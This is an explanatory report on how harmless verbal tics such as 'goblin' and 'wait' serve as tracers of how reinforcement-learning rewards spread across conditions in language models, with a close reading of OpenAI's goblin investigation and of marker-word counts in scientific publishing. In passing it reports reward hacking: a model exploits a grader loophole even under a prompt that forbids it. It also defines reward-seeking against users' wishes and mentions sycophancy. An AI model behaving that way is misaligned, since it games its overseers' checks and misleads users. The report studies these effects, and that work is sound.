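# Harmless verbal habits as tracers of how reward spreads in language models

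## What a tracer is and how reward shapes a language model

Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, pick up odd verbal habits in training, like overusing a particular word, punctuation mark or metaphor. Most of these habits are harmless. When developers reward a model for behaving a certain way in one setting, its behaviour changes in other settings too. It is hard to study how far this effect reaches and by what path, but verbal habits help because they are easy to count.

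A tracer is a harmless, easily counted behaviour that shows where the effect of a training signal has spread. The name comes from hydrology, where researchers put dye into a stream and look for it downstream. A natural tracer arises by accident and is noticed later. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one, in which a reward meant for one chat personality made goblin metaphors more common elsewhere. Experimenters introduce a planted tracer on purpose, so they know its origin.

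### The training stages

A language model is a network with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Pretraining adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. The resulting model does little besides continue text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it produced George W. Bush's name, followed by text about the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and the calendar for 2009.

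Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. The model still predicts tokens, but now on example answers to questions. It learns to imitate these answers, so words that are common in them become more likely in its own. Other models can write the examples, as they did for most of the roughly one million used in Tülu 3, an openly documented training recipe.

Preference training uses judgements about which of two answers is better. In the older method, developers use the judgements to train a reward model that can score any answer, then use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs. Reinforcement learning also works without preferences when a program can check the answer and assign the reward, as in mathematics or code. In this report, "grader" means whatever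 does the scoring, whether a reward model, a program or another language model acting as judge. The model being trained is called the policy, a rule that gives each possible output a probability. A rollout is an output the policy produces for scoring.

### One prompt, four rollouts

Take an invented case. The prompt is "Why is the sky blue?" and the policy writes four rollouts, which the grader scores 9, 6, 5 and 4. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), turns each score into an advantage by comparing it with the group:

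$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The mean is 6 and the standard deviation about 1.87, so the advantages are +1.60, 0, −0.53 and −1.07. Training then makes the tokens of the top rollout more likely and those of the bottom two less likely.

Suppose the top rollout explained the scattering of light clearly and also compared the atmosphere to a lantern for no particular reason. Lambert explains that GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so "lantern" receives +1.60, as do the words that explain the physics. *Harnessing Image Question Dependence for Better VLM Test-time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same problem with generic templates and formatting phrases, which receive as much credit as the useful content around them.

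Over thousands of prompts, most of this luck cancels out, because lanterns turn up in poor answers about as often as in good ones. But if the grader scores lantern answers slightly higher, or if good answers tend to contain lanterns for some other reason, a small push in the same direction repeats at every step. Newer methods, such as the one in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026), place each reward mainly on the tokens that bear on it, so a word that merely appears in a good answer would presumably gain less.

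Reinforcement learning can only reward what the policy already produces at least occasionally. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) traced the word "wait", which reasoning models write before they recheck a step. In 18 reinforcement learning runs that started from models lacking the word, accuracy on a mathematics test rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, yet in 17 of them "wait" stayed below 0.05 per 1,000 tokens. When the starting model already used the word, the published OLMo-3 recipe raised its rate from about 5 to about 12.7 per 1,000 tokens, but another recipe applied to the same model did not multiply the rate.

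Many runs also penalise the policy for drifting away from the model it started as. With a penalty of strength β, the best attainable policy has a known form. For any one prompt, it is:

$$p_{\text{best}}(y) = \frac{p_{\text{start}}(y)\,\exp(r_y/\beta)}{\sum_{z} p_{\text{start}}(z)\,\exp(r_z/\beta)}$$

The optimal policy multiplies the starting probability of each output *y* by a factor that grows with its reward, then divides by a sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. That sum includes only outputs to the same prompt, so rewards on other prompts do not affect the result. If every output to a prompt earns the same reward, the optimal policy on that prompt is the starting model. In a policy that reached this optimum, rewards on one prompt would not affect outputs on another, so any such effect must come from how real training proceeds.

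### Four routes from one condition to another

A condition is any setting in training or use that an observer can tell apart from others, such as a system prompt (the standing instruction placed before a conversation), a type of task or a language. A rewarded behaviour spreads when it appears in conditions where no grader rewarded it. If graders rewarded a habit in condition A and it is later found in condition B, it could have got there in at least four ways.

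The most direct is through shared parameters within a single training run. The same numbers produce the answers in A and in B, so an adjustment made for A's sake changes B as well. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, use a known identity to write the effect out for *N* prompts:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log \pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x'} \text{Cov}_{y'}\big[\,r(x',y'),\; K\big((x,y),(x',y')\big)\big]$$

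*K* measures how much a small step that makes output *y′* more likely on prompt *x′* also makes *y* more likely on *x*. Training on *x′* makes *y* more likely on *x* if the outputs that overlap with *y* in this sense earn more reward than the others, and less likely if they earn less. If each prompt had its own parameters, *K* would be zero between different prompts, and training on one would not affect outputs on another.

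Their experiment used a model with about 100,000 parameters, small enough to compute every probability exactly. The model multiplied single digits on 64 prompts, and the grader accepted the right answer and one designated wrong answer for each prompt. When every prompt had a different designated wrong answer, these answers' share of the probability on accepted answers fell from 12.8% to 2.5%. When all 64 prompts had the same one, that share ended at 16.0%. In a control with separate parameters for each prompt, the number of prompts with the same wrong answer made almost no difference.

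Shared parameters can also drive a habit down, because every prompt whose grader rejects the habit pushes against it. The evidence for this suppression is stronger than the evidence for amplification. The ten runs in which all prompts shared the wrong answer ended between 2% and 56%, with a median below the starting level, and clear amplification appeared only with larger steps or a different optimiser.

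The same thing can happen in larger models. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, fine-tuned small open models on answers containing the word "Goblin" under one system prompt, then counted the word under others. After training under "You are a helpful assistant", the model Qwen3-4B used the word in 56.0% of answers with that prompt and in 39.4% with other prompts. The habit spread less when the training prompt was more distinctive. The spread was narrower the further the model's internal state under the training prompt lay from its default state. The correlation for this model, averaged over four trained behaviours, was 0.72.

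That was imitation, with no reward involved, but Zhao and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning on coding problems whose grader had a loophole. After training, the model exploited the loophole in 49.8% of answers under the training prompt and in 53.6% under a prompt that forbade it.

A habit can also spread through training text, because developers often reuse a model's outputs as training examples, including any verbal tics. Lambert describes how the developers of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, filtered its outputs into roughly 800,000 fine-tuning examples after a large reinforcement learning stage. Several laboratories now train separate specialist models and distil them into one general model, which learns to match the specialists' predictions and can pick up their mannerisms too. "Wait" spread mostly through reused outputs. Kou and colleagues examined 14 models fine-tuned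 on reasoning text, all from starting models that did not use the word, and 13 had picked it up. Unlike shared parameters, training text can carry a habit from one generation of models to the next, and researchers can search the text for it.

B's own grader may also favour the habit. From outside this looks just like spread, but strictly it isn't, because the habit earned its reward in B. This is plausible because reward models share some biases. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models. All preferred a wrong answer stated flatly to the same answer with a hedge, and all agreed too often with users who were mistaken. Their scores also correlated weakly with how closely a text resembled the writing of particular language models, at around 0.1 on average and 0.2 to 0.4 for some models. But they didn't share every bias, since an older reward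 model favoured long answers and several newer ones penalised them. Researchers therefore need to measure whether A's and B's graders both favour a given word, by scoring B's outputs with and without it.

The remaining route is through the model's beliefs about graders. A model might have come to believe that graders favour a certain style, and use that style whenever it thinks a grader is reading. This is a form of reward-seeking, which means acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards, even against the wishes of users or developers. The habit would then depend on the belief, so telling the model something different about its grader should change the habit without further training.

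Several of these mechanisms can operate at once. Shared parameters might carry a habit from A to B in one run, and reusing that model's outputs as training data might then entrench the habit in the next model. We can't tell these mechanisms apart from a count of the habit in B alone.

### Causes other than training

Some habits come from the prompt rather than from training, as when a system prompt asks for playful language. Prompts alone can have large effects. When Zhao and colleagues instructed Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests, its acceptance rate rose from 0% to 76.1% before they had trained it.

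Human fashion can also make a word more common in a model's answers, because people who start using the word more put it in their questions and the answers echo it. A fashion should show up fairly evenly across conditions, which is why OpenAI thought it an unlikely source of the goblins. The mix of subjects can also change which words appear. A month with more questions about fantasy novels will contain more mentions of dragons. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review, defines a verbal tic as an expression "only weakly tied to local communicative need". It calls for repeated observations in comparable contexts and for a baseline of prose with a similar purpose and audience.

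### Four measures

Rate per response is the number of responses that contain the habit at least once, out of a fixed number such as 10,000. Counting responses keeps one eccentric answer from dominating, such as a solution quoted by Kou and colleagues that contains "wait" 36 times. However, a longer answer has more room for any given word, and the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that answers tend to grow over training when the reward model scores longer answers higher. A count per 1,000 tokens adjusts for length, so length is the first thing to check when the two rates disagree.

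Absolute increase is the later rate minus the earlier one. Relative increase is that difference divided by the earlier rate. Invented numbers show how far apart the two can be:

| Responses with the habit, per 10,000 | Condition A | Condition B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 | 1 |
| After training | 300 | 3 |
| Absolute increase | 200 | 2 |
| Relative increase | 200% (threefold) | 200% (threefold) |

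The relative increase is identical in both conditions, but the absolute increase differs a hundredfold. A user of B would probably never notice the change, but the relative increase is more useful for identifying the mechanism. Training acts on log-probabilities, and adding the same amount to a rare word's log-probability multiplies its rate by the same factor whether the rate began at 100 or at 1. We would therefore expect matching relative increases if a single shared update had raised the word's log-probability equally in both conditions. Two biased graders could also produce this match, so it does not prove that the update was shared.

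Detecting a relative increase from a low rate also takes a large sample. If the true rate is 1 per 10,000, a sample of 10,000 responses will contain three or more hits about 8% of the time by chance, which could be mistaken for a tripling. With a million responses, a tripling would mean roughly 300 hits instead of 100, leaving little doubt that the rate had risen.

A condition's share of all mentions is the fraction of occurrences that fall in that condition. It depends on traffic as well as behaviour. Suppose A supplies 5% of all responses in the table's example, with at most one mention in each. A's share is then 84% both before and after training, even though the habit has tripled everywhere. A high share shows where a habit is concentrated, which is a good clue to its source, but it doesn't show whether the habit has grown elsewhere.

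### What makes a good tracer

A program should be able to count a tracer without anyone's judgement. String matching is reliable if the list of spellings is complete. Language models used as judges are less reliable. Kou and colleagues found that an automated judge of whether models were revising their reasoning could reverse the trend that human labels showed.

A tracer's baseline rate, meaning how often it occurs before the training under study, should be low so that a small effect stands out. But a planted tracer's rate can also be too low. At 1 response in 10,000, with eight rollouts per prompt, the habit appears about once in every 1,250 prompts, so there are very few occurrences to reward. An experimenter may have to raise the rate by fine-tuning first.

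A tracer should be unrelated to the quality of the answer. Otherwise, graders in B will reward or punish it for their own reasons. "Wait" is a poor tracer by this standard because it often comes just before a real check of the work, and length is worse. A tracer should also be harmless, so that researchers can let it spread and watch. Users should be unlikely to copy it, because a word that catches on among people comes back in their prompts and later in the text used to train new models.

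### Where the comparison with dye breaks down

Much of how hydrologists use tracers also applies to language models. Atmospheric scientists release perfluorocarbons, which do not occur in nature, so any they detect downwind must have come from the release. They can release a different compound from each of several places at once, and an experimenter could likewise reward a different word in each condition.

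Unlike a dye, a rewarded habit alters the flow it traces. In the example of the four rollouts, a grader that gives extra points for "lantern" changes which rollouts count as above average, so everything else in those rollouts gains credit too. Zhao and colleagues found direct evidence of a disturbance, though from imitation rather than reward. They trained a model on the goblin habit with no system prompt, then trained it to be sycophantic under a different prompt. Without the goblin stage, sycophancy was 20.7 percentage points more common under its training prompt than under others. With the goblin stage, the gap fell to 7.4 points, so a harmless word had made an unrelated behaviour spread more widely. The size of the effect varied between pairs of behaviours. The word was also in every training answer by design, and a weaker habit would presumably disturb training less.

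A habit also differs from dye in that its total amount can change. Diluting dye leaves the total the same, so a hydrologist can calculate a volume of water from the dye's concentration. Training can make a habit more common or remove it entirely. In one run, Kou and colleagues fine-tuned a model to say "wait", and reinforcement learning then erased the habit. So if a tracer is missing from condition B, it may never have reached it, or it may have arrived and then disappeared.

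## The goblin case at OpenAI

The word "goblin" is probably the best-documented natural tracer so far. OpenAI published its investigation on 29 April 2026, about five months after it first clearly saw creature metaphors becoming more common in ChatGPT's answers. The company measured the habit at several points as it spread, which few developers have done for any verbal habit. But it reported no controlled experiment and gave no absolute rates in the text of its account.

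### From complaints to a personality

In November 2025, soon after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Without a baseline, the 175% rise could mean a move from 4 to 11 mentions per million responses or from 4 to 11 per thousand. OpenAI did not find the level especially alarming at the time.

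The habit became harder to ignore with GPT-5.4, in March 2026. In the Hacker News thread *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, the user pants2 estimated that the word "goblin" turned up in over half of conversations and described a chat where it appeared three times in four messages, once in "this stuff turns into legal goblins fast". Other users offered theories, for instance that such metaphors pack a lot of meaning about messy systems into one word, or that the word was a watermark. The thread is good evidence that users could see the habit, but it doesn't give a reliable rate, since people who search their chat histories because a word annoys them are not a fair sample.

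A second internal analysis produced the first real clue. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the one named Nerdy had a system prompt asking for an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise" mentor who undercuts pretension with playful language. According to OpenAI, Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses and 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Dividing each group's share of mentions by its share of responses gives the ratio of the two mention rates:

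$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx \frac{26.7}{0.342} \approx 78$$

Nerdy responses mentioned goblins at nearly 27 times the average rate, and all other responses at about a third of the average rate. The rate was therefore 78 times as high in Nerdy responses as in the others.

OpenAI took this concentration as evidence against a broad internet trend. That seems right for a trend among the general public, but is less convincing for one among people who choose a Nerdy personality, who may also ask more about fantasy games. The 78-fold ratio combines the effects of the system prompt, the training and the users' own interests.

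After OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March, GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned goblins less often, which OpenAI attributes to the retirement. If the model had then mentioned goblins to former Nerdy users as often as to everyone else, total mentions would have fallen by about 66%. Such a drop requires no change to the model's parameters, so it shows how much the prompt brought out the habit but is little evidence of how the model acquired it.

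### The reward audit

Because goblin mentions seemed to rise from one release to the next, OpenAI suspected the training that teaches models to follow personality instructions. Staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare rollouts containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with rollouts on the same task that contained neither. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring outputs with either word higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

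Comparing outputs on the same task was a good choice because it controls for users' interests. If a user asks about dragons, for example, both answers respond to the same question, so the topic can't explain why one scores higher.

OpenAI does not give the number of datasets behind the 76.2% figure, but the smallest number that could produce it is 21, with 16 favouring creature words. If the reward had been unrelated to the words, and each dataset equally likely to favour or disfavour them, 16 or more out of 21 would have favoured them only about 1.3% of the time. That would be fairly strong evidence if the reward had been picked out in advance. It would be weaker if the reward were the most striking of many, because a search through dozens of signals will often turn up a pattern like this by chance. The production data had already pointed to Nerdy, however, which makes a coincidence much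 less likely.

The share of datasets in which the reward favoured goblin answers also shows only the direction of the preference, not its size. The reward might have favoured them slightly or strongly, and how fast we would expect the habit to grow depends on which. Researchers have since started trying to measure this. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which Apollo Research published on 3 December with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for quantifying which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning.

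The audit also does not establish that the reward favoured the words themselves. Answers that mention goblins are probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was supposed to favour playfulness. Staff could have checked by replacing "goblin" with a plain word in the same output and scoring it again, but the company reports no such test. The distinction may not matter much for how the habit grew, since an algorithm that credits every token in a good answer will reinforce "goblin" in either case. It does matter for the repair, because if the words only accompanied a playful style, a reward for playfulness could reinforce some other mannerism after the goblins had gone.

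### Goblins without the Nerdy prompt

OpenAI applied the reward only under the Nerdy prompt, so the audit could not explain why goblins also appeared without that prompt. The company therefore tracked the rate of mentions during training in samples with and without the prompt. As mentions rose under the Nerdy prompt, they rose by "nearly the same relative proportion" in the other samples. OpenAI concluded that the habit had probably transferred from Nerdy training to the model's general behaviour.

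Equal relative rises can differ greatly in absolute size. Suppose that Nerdy responses start at 78 mentions per 10,000 and other responses at 1, to match the ratio above. If both rates triple, the Nerdy rate rises by 156 mentions per 10,000 and the other rate by only 2. But there are 39 times as many other responses, so they still add half as many new mentions as Nerdy responses do. A single shared update would produce equal relative rises, but we cannot infer from them whether the habit was ever common outside Nerdy.

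It also leaves the 78-fold gap unexplained. If two rates grow by the same factor, the ratio between them stays where it was, so the gap must have opened at some other point. A chart in OpenAI's account suggests when. It compares "goblin" mentions in GPT-5.4 with those in GPT-5.2 for each personality:

| Personality | Change in mentions | Multiple of GPT-5.2 level |
|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% | 39.8 |
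| Quirky | +737% | 8.4 |
| Friendly | +265% | 3.7 |
| Default | +64% | 1.6 |
| Efficient, Professional | decrease | below 1 |

These changes differ greatly in relative size. If the figures are rates, and goblin use outside Nerdy had grown as much as it did in Default, the gap in GPT-5.2 would have been roughly 78 × 1.64 / 39.8, or about 3. Goblin use grew faster in other personalities than in Default, so the true figure may be somewhat higher. Still, it looks as though Nerdy users of GPT-5.2 saw only a few times as many goblins as everyone else, and that most of the gap opened between those two releases.

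Both findings could be correct, because one follows samples during training and the other compares finished models in use. Graders in later training might have pushed the word back down in plain answers. The samples without the Nerdy prompt might also have included many from other playful settings. OpenAI does not reconcile the two findings. The chart is better evidence of how far the habit reached users, and it shows little effect for most of them. The tracking during training is more informative about the mechanism, but it would be much more useful with the curves and the sampling method.

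The Quirky and Friendly personalities sound more like Nerdy than Efficient and Professional do, and in the chart they also gained more goblins. One would expect this if a habit spreads most easily to similar conditions, but also if Quirky and Friendly had their own rewards that favored goblins.

A controlled study prompted by the case gives some reason to doubt that Nerdy training alone would spread the word widely. Zhao and colleagues taught small models to say "goblin" under 15 prompts, including one with OpenAI's Nerdy wording, which they call Playful Mentor. When Qwen3-4B was trained under Playful Mentor, the habit stayed mostly confined to that prompt, with a rate 61.9 percentage points higher there than under other prompts. When it was trained under the generic helpful-assistant prompt, the gap was 16.6 points.

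In a separate comparison, Zhao and colleagues first taught the model the goblin habit with no system prompt, then taught it again under one of three other prompts. This earlier training reduced the average gap from 63.5 points to 4.8. OpenAI's models also go through many stages of training, so if some goblins already appeared in ordinary answers, later Nerdy training may have made them more common everywhere. The experiment used imitation instead of reward, so it shows only that this is possible.

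### The feedback loop

OpenAI explains the growth of the habit as a loop:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded outputs contain a distinctive verbal tic.
3. The tic becomes more common in rollouts.
4. Developers use rollouts as examples for SFT.
5. The model becomes even more inclined to produce the tic.

The evidence is strongest for the early part of this account. We know that training rewarded playfulness because OpenAI built the reward for that purpose. The audit measured the association between high scores and creature words, and the tracking measured the rise in mentions over training. OpenAI infers that the reward caused the rise, which is reasonable because reinforcement learning makes high-scoring outputs more likely. But other rewards acted on the same model at the same time and may have contributed.

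OpenAI's evidence that rollouts were reused comes from a search of the SFT data for GPT-5.5, which found "many datapoints" containing "goblin" or "gremlin". OpenAI does not report how many there were, the size of the dataset, or how many of the examples came from Nerdy rollouts. Some would be there anyway, because people ask for stories about goblins. OpenAI investigated further and identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics too, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. Staff had evidently looked at the contexts of at least some words, which makes the finding more credible than a string search alone.

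Nobody measured the final step, in which training on those examples would strengthen the habit. GPT-5.5 mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality, and this is the clearest sign that the habit no longer depended on the prompt. However, GPT-5.5 began training before the company had found the cause, so it may have received the Nerdy reward as well as the contaminated examples. Controlled work on other habits shows that reused outputs can pass on a verbal tic, so the step is plausible, but how much it contributed here is unknown.

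The tracking counts against the idea that reuse explains everything outside Nerdy, without any transfer through shared parameters. If the samples came from a single reinforcement learning run, mentions without the prompt rose during that run, before anyone could have turned its rollouts into training examples. Reuse could then explain only the growth from one model generation to the next. OpenAI says it tracked rates "over training", which fits a single run but doesn't quite confirm it.

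A shared bias among rewards is harder to dismiss. OpenAI reports that the Nerdy reward stood out, but other rewards could still have favored the same words less strongly. A weak preference applied to most training prompts could have as much effect as a strong one applied to a few. OpenAI must have most of the data needed to check this, since its audit already compared outputs with and without the words. Publishing the result for every reward, not only the most striking one, would do much to settle the question.

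### Goblins before GPT-5.1

The habit predates the first measurements of it. OpenAI acknowledges that it may have begun before GPT-5.1 and links to a Reddit thread about how ChatGPT refers to people. *The Gremlins and Goblins in ChatGPT* (2026), a post on Ace Linguist's blog, gives more precise dates from a search of old chats for both words. "Gremlin" first appeared on 23 November 2024, in a chat with GPT-4o, about a year before GPT-5.1. It reappeared on 23 March 2025 and was frequent through April. "Goblin" first appeared on 27 March 2025, probably also from GPT-4o, although that conversation no longer loads. GPT-5 used "gremlin" on 8 August 2025.

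These chats come from one person, and there is no count of how many contained neither word, so they show that the words appeared but not how common they were. Ace Linguist suspects that the words came from social media. Tumblr users have long called themselves gremlins and goblins, and in 2024 OpenAI reportedly made separate deals for Tumblr's and Reddit's data. The author admits having no evidence about which models were trained on that text. The blog also reports that the creatures seem to come up in casual conversation and never came up in Codex sessions conducted in an authoritative tone.

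An earlier origin does not rule out the Nerdy reward as a cause, since the model had to mention goblins sometimes before any reward could favour them. Pretraining on social media might have supplied the first mentions, and the reward might have multiplied them. But the early sightings are a reason to doubt that the Nerdy reward explains the whole habit, particularly as OpenAI does not say when it started using that reward.

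The Nerdy explanation accounts least well for the 175% rise after GPT-5.1. At the launch, OpenAI described GPT-5.1 Instant, ChatGPT's most used model, as warmer and more conversational by default, and introduced new controls over tone. If creature words belong to a casual register, a model that speaks more casually will use them more, even without any reward for mentioning goblins. A count of other casual expressions over the same weeks would help test this. If they rose as much as "goblin", the general change in tone would be the simpler explanation.

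### The fixes, and why GPT-5.5 kept the habit

Besides retiring Nerdy, OpenAI removed the reward signal that favoured goblins and filtered training data that contained creature words. GPT-5.5 had started training before staff found the cause. Employees testing the model in Codex noticed the goblins at once, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt. As quoted in coverage of OpenAI's account, the instruction forbids talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the user's query. OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction, for users who like the creatures.

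The instruction suppresses the words without changing what the model learned. It also got the public puzzling over the habit a day or two before OpenAI explained it. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* (2026), a blog post from that interval, reports that Arena, a site where people compare models, confirmed the pattern in its own traffic. Arena gave the models no instruction about creatures, so it could observe how GPT-5.5 behaved without one.

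The same post describes attempts to elicit goblins through OpenAI's API, which mostly failed. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins in none of ten answers when asked what it would want to discuss about fantasy and adventure. When asked to name a creature starting with G, it answered "giraffe" all ten times, while the older GPT-5.2 answered "goblin" five times. The author took this as evidence against the goblin habit being an artefact of preference training, and leaned towards explaining it as a state that coding personas sometimes bring out.

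Ten answers per question were too few to support that conclusion. A model that used the word in a quarter of its answers would still leave it out of all ten about 6% of the time. More importantly, the questions asked about creatures, whereas the habit was to use creatures as metaphors for something else. A commenter on *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* had asked GPT-5.5 for a wry sense of humour and did get goblins. After the commenter praised them, goblins and tiny hats appeared in every other turn. Anyone using a verbal habit as a tracer has to count it in the kind of writing where it occurs.

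The same comment shows how users can contaminate the count. Another commenter had started calling GPT-5 a "research goblin", which puts the word into the prompt. Since April 2026 many more people have had reason to mention goblins to ChatGPT, so later production figures will be harder to interpret unless someone excludes conversations in which the user used the word first.

There may be a more targeted fix than banning words. Zhao and colleagues added a penalty that keeps a model's answers under its default prompt close to those it gave before training. When they taught Qwen3-4B to say "goblin" under the helpful-assistant prompt, the penalty cut its use of the word under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%, while use under the training prompt rose slightly. Mixing the original model's own default answers into training worked about as well. Developers could apply either method without knowing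 which habit would spread, whereas filtering catches only the creatures someone has already noticed. It is not yet known whether either method would work on a verbal tic in a large model trained by reinforcement learning.

### The missing numbers and runs

Absolute rates would be the easiest missing detail for OpenAI to publish, since it must have had them to calculate its percentages. A commentary, *how an rl glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, lists absolute rates among the omissions, along with confidence intervals, the distribution across types of task, and the separate contributions of the prompt, the reward model, the SFT data and users who imitate the model.

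Measuring each contribution separately would require new training runs. One run would leave out the Nerdy reward and keep everything else. If mentions of goblins then stayed at their starting rate both with and without the Nerdy prompt, the reward caused the growth in both cases. If they still rose, some other reward or the data must have contributed. Another run would keep the reward but remove creature words from the model-written examples. If goblin mentions still spread beyond the Nerdy prompt, reused text could not have caused the spread in that run.

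OpenAI's repair does not substitute for these runs, because the company removed the reward and filtered the data together. Even if a later model never mentioned goblins, it would be unclear which change had worked. The filter could also hide a remaining bias if some other reward still favours creatures but the model now mentions them too rarely for that reward to reinforce.

### Later statements and other developers

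No other large developer seems to have published anything comparable since. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* examined official documents and public discussion for eight developers up to 1 October 2026 and found few comparable measurements for the newest models. None of the company statements it describes traces a phrase to a particular reward. OpenAI's September note on the communication style of GPT-6 Sol and Luna addresses stock terminology and awkward phrasing with side-by-side examples but gives no overall rate for any tic. Anthropic responds to complaints about jargon and opaque phrasing on its release page for Claude Opus 5.5, but also gives no counts of particular expressions.

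Developers do publish numbers for related problems. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 reports an automated audit of sycophancy, meaning excessive praise, agreement or contrition, with about 4,000 investigations per model. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 and its predecessor 1.77. OpenAI's closest precedent is also about sycophancy. In May 2025 the company described how an update to GPT-4o had made the model overly validating. Standard evaluations and preference signals had missed the change, and OpenAI reversed it. Sycophancy isn't a tracer in the sense used here, because it could mislead users and a program can't count it by matching strings.

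The closest equivalent to a tracer report from another developer comes from the Chinese company Xiaomi, and it concerns actions instead of words. According to *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, Xiaomi found that its MiMo-V2.6-Pro model tended to repeat tool calls, which are requests to outside software. It counted a repetition whenever a single response called the same tool with the same arguments more than once, a definition that a program could apply. The rates varied with the software framework around the model. Three days after the launch on 22 September 2026, Xiaomi replaced the model with a corrected version under the same name. An outsider counting a habit before and after the replacement would have combined data from two different models without knowing it.

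## Counting marker words in published writing

Marker words are words that became much more frequent after chat assistants appeared, or that models overuse. For example, "delve", "intricate" and "underscore" became far more common in scientific writing after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Anyone can count these words in published papers, whereas only OpenAI could count goblins across ChatGPT's traffic. Marker words are attractive natural tracers because archives hold millions of dated texts from before and after the change. But people chose what to publish, so a count of published words measures a model's habits only indirectly.

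### Projecting a word's trend

Word use drifts anyway, so a plain comparison of the years before and after 2022 would mistake old trends for new ones. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, borrowed a solution from studies of excess deaths during the COVID pandemic, which compare observed deaths with the number that earlier years would lead one to expect. They took 15.1 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024 and calculated the share of each year's abstracts that contained a given word at least once. The expected share for 2024, *q*, comes from the shares in 2021 and 2022:

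$$q = p_{2022} + 2\max(p_{2022} - p_{2021},\ 0)$$

If a word was becoming more common, the formula extends its rise for two more years. If it was becoming less common, the formula holds it at its 2022 level, which keeps the estimated excess conservative. The formula leaves out 2023 data because chat assistants might already have affected them. If *p* is the share observed in 2024 and *q* is the share the formula projects for that year, the excess ratio is *p*/*q* and the excess gap is *p* − *q*.

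In *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, Thelwall and Kousha (2026) counted 80 suspected marker terms in 1.25 million articles from the publisher MDPI. "Crucial" appeared in 29.8% of the full texts in 2021 and 30.0% in 2022, so the formula gives 30.0 + 2 × 0.2 = 30.4% for 2024. The observed share was 59.5%, which gives an excess ratio of 59.5/30.4, or about 1.96, and a gap of 29.1 percentage points. "Underscores" rose from 0.7% in 2022 to 15.6% in 2024, which gives a much larger ratio of about 22 but a gap of only 14.9 points, so the ratio is more useful for finding rare marker words and the gap for common ones.

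In the biomedical abstracts, "delves" was 28 times as common in 2024 as projected. Kobak and colleagues ran the same calculation for every year from 2013 to see how unusual this was. They found 190 excess words in the pandemic year 2021, almost all of them about subject matter, such as "remdesivir". In 2024 they found 454, and 379 of those were style words, a pattern that a new research topic would not produce.

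The gap also gives a minimum for the share of abstracts that a model had processed, because if untouched abstracts would have followed the trend, every surplus abstract must have passed through a model. Combining words raises this minimum. Kobak and colleagues averaged the results from 291 rarer words and from ten common ones to get 13.5% for 2024. The assumption could be wrong, since authors might have started using the words themselves, and Kobak and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish this from model use.

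Gray (2025), in *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, searched full texts from all fields and used a baseline that was cruder but harder to exceed. Gray assumed that the fastest yearly growth between 2017 and 2022 had continued through 2023 and 2024. The number of papers containing at least two of eight marker words still exceeded this projection, and the excess equalled 12.2% of all papers published in 2024. The number containing two of the control words "red", "blue" and "yellow" did not exceed its projection.

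### Across fields and languages

The largest study of engineering, *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (Cokyasar, 2026), covers 1.8 million articles from 256 journals. It projects word use to the end of 2025 from the trend between 2015 and November 2022. From March 2023 onwards, 31 marker words appeared in abstracts 82% more often than projected. When the analysis was repeated with false ChatGPT release dates of November 2018, 2019 and 2020, the differences from the projection were only 4% to 7%. The words became more common in all fourteen subject categories, with increases ranging from 38% in operations research to 96% in general engineering and computer science. In a random sample of 12,866 full texts, the same words were 99% more common after ChatGPT's release than before it, but this comparison doesn't account for any earlier trend.

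Cokyasar also tracked four control words from the same formal register: "moreover", "vital", "holistic" and "state-of-the-art". These should have risen too if academic prose had simply become more formal, but they fell 16% below projection. The fall comes almost entirely from "moreover". In a sample that limited each journal's contribution, it appeared about 500 times per million words against a projected 621, while the other three together matched their projection almost exactly. Thelwall and Kousha, who included "moreover" because chatbots listed it when asked for words that models overuse, also found it declining and suspect that models avoid it. So "moreover" is probably not a neutral control, but the other three are still evidence against a general turn to formality.

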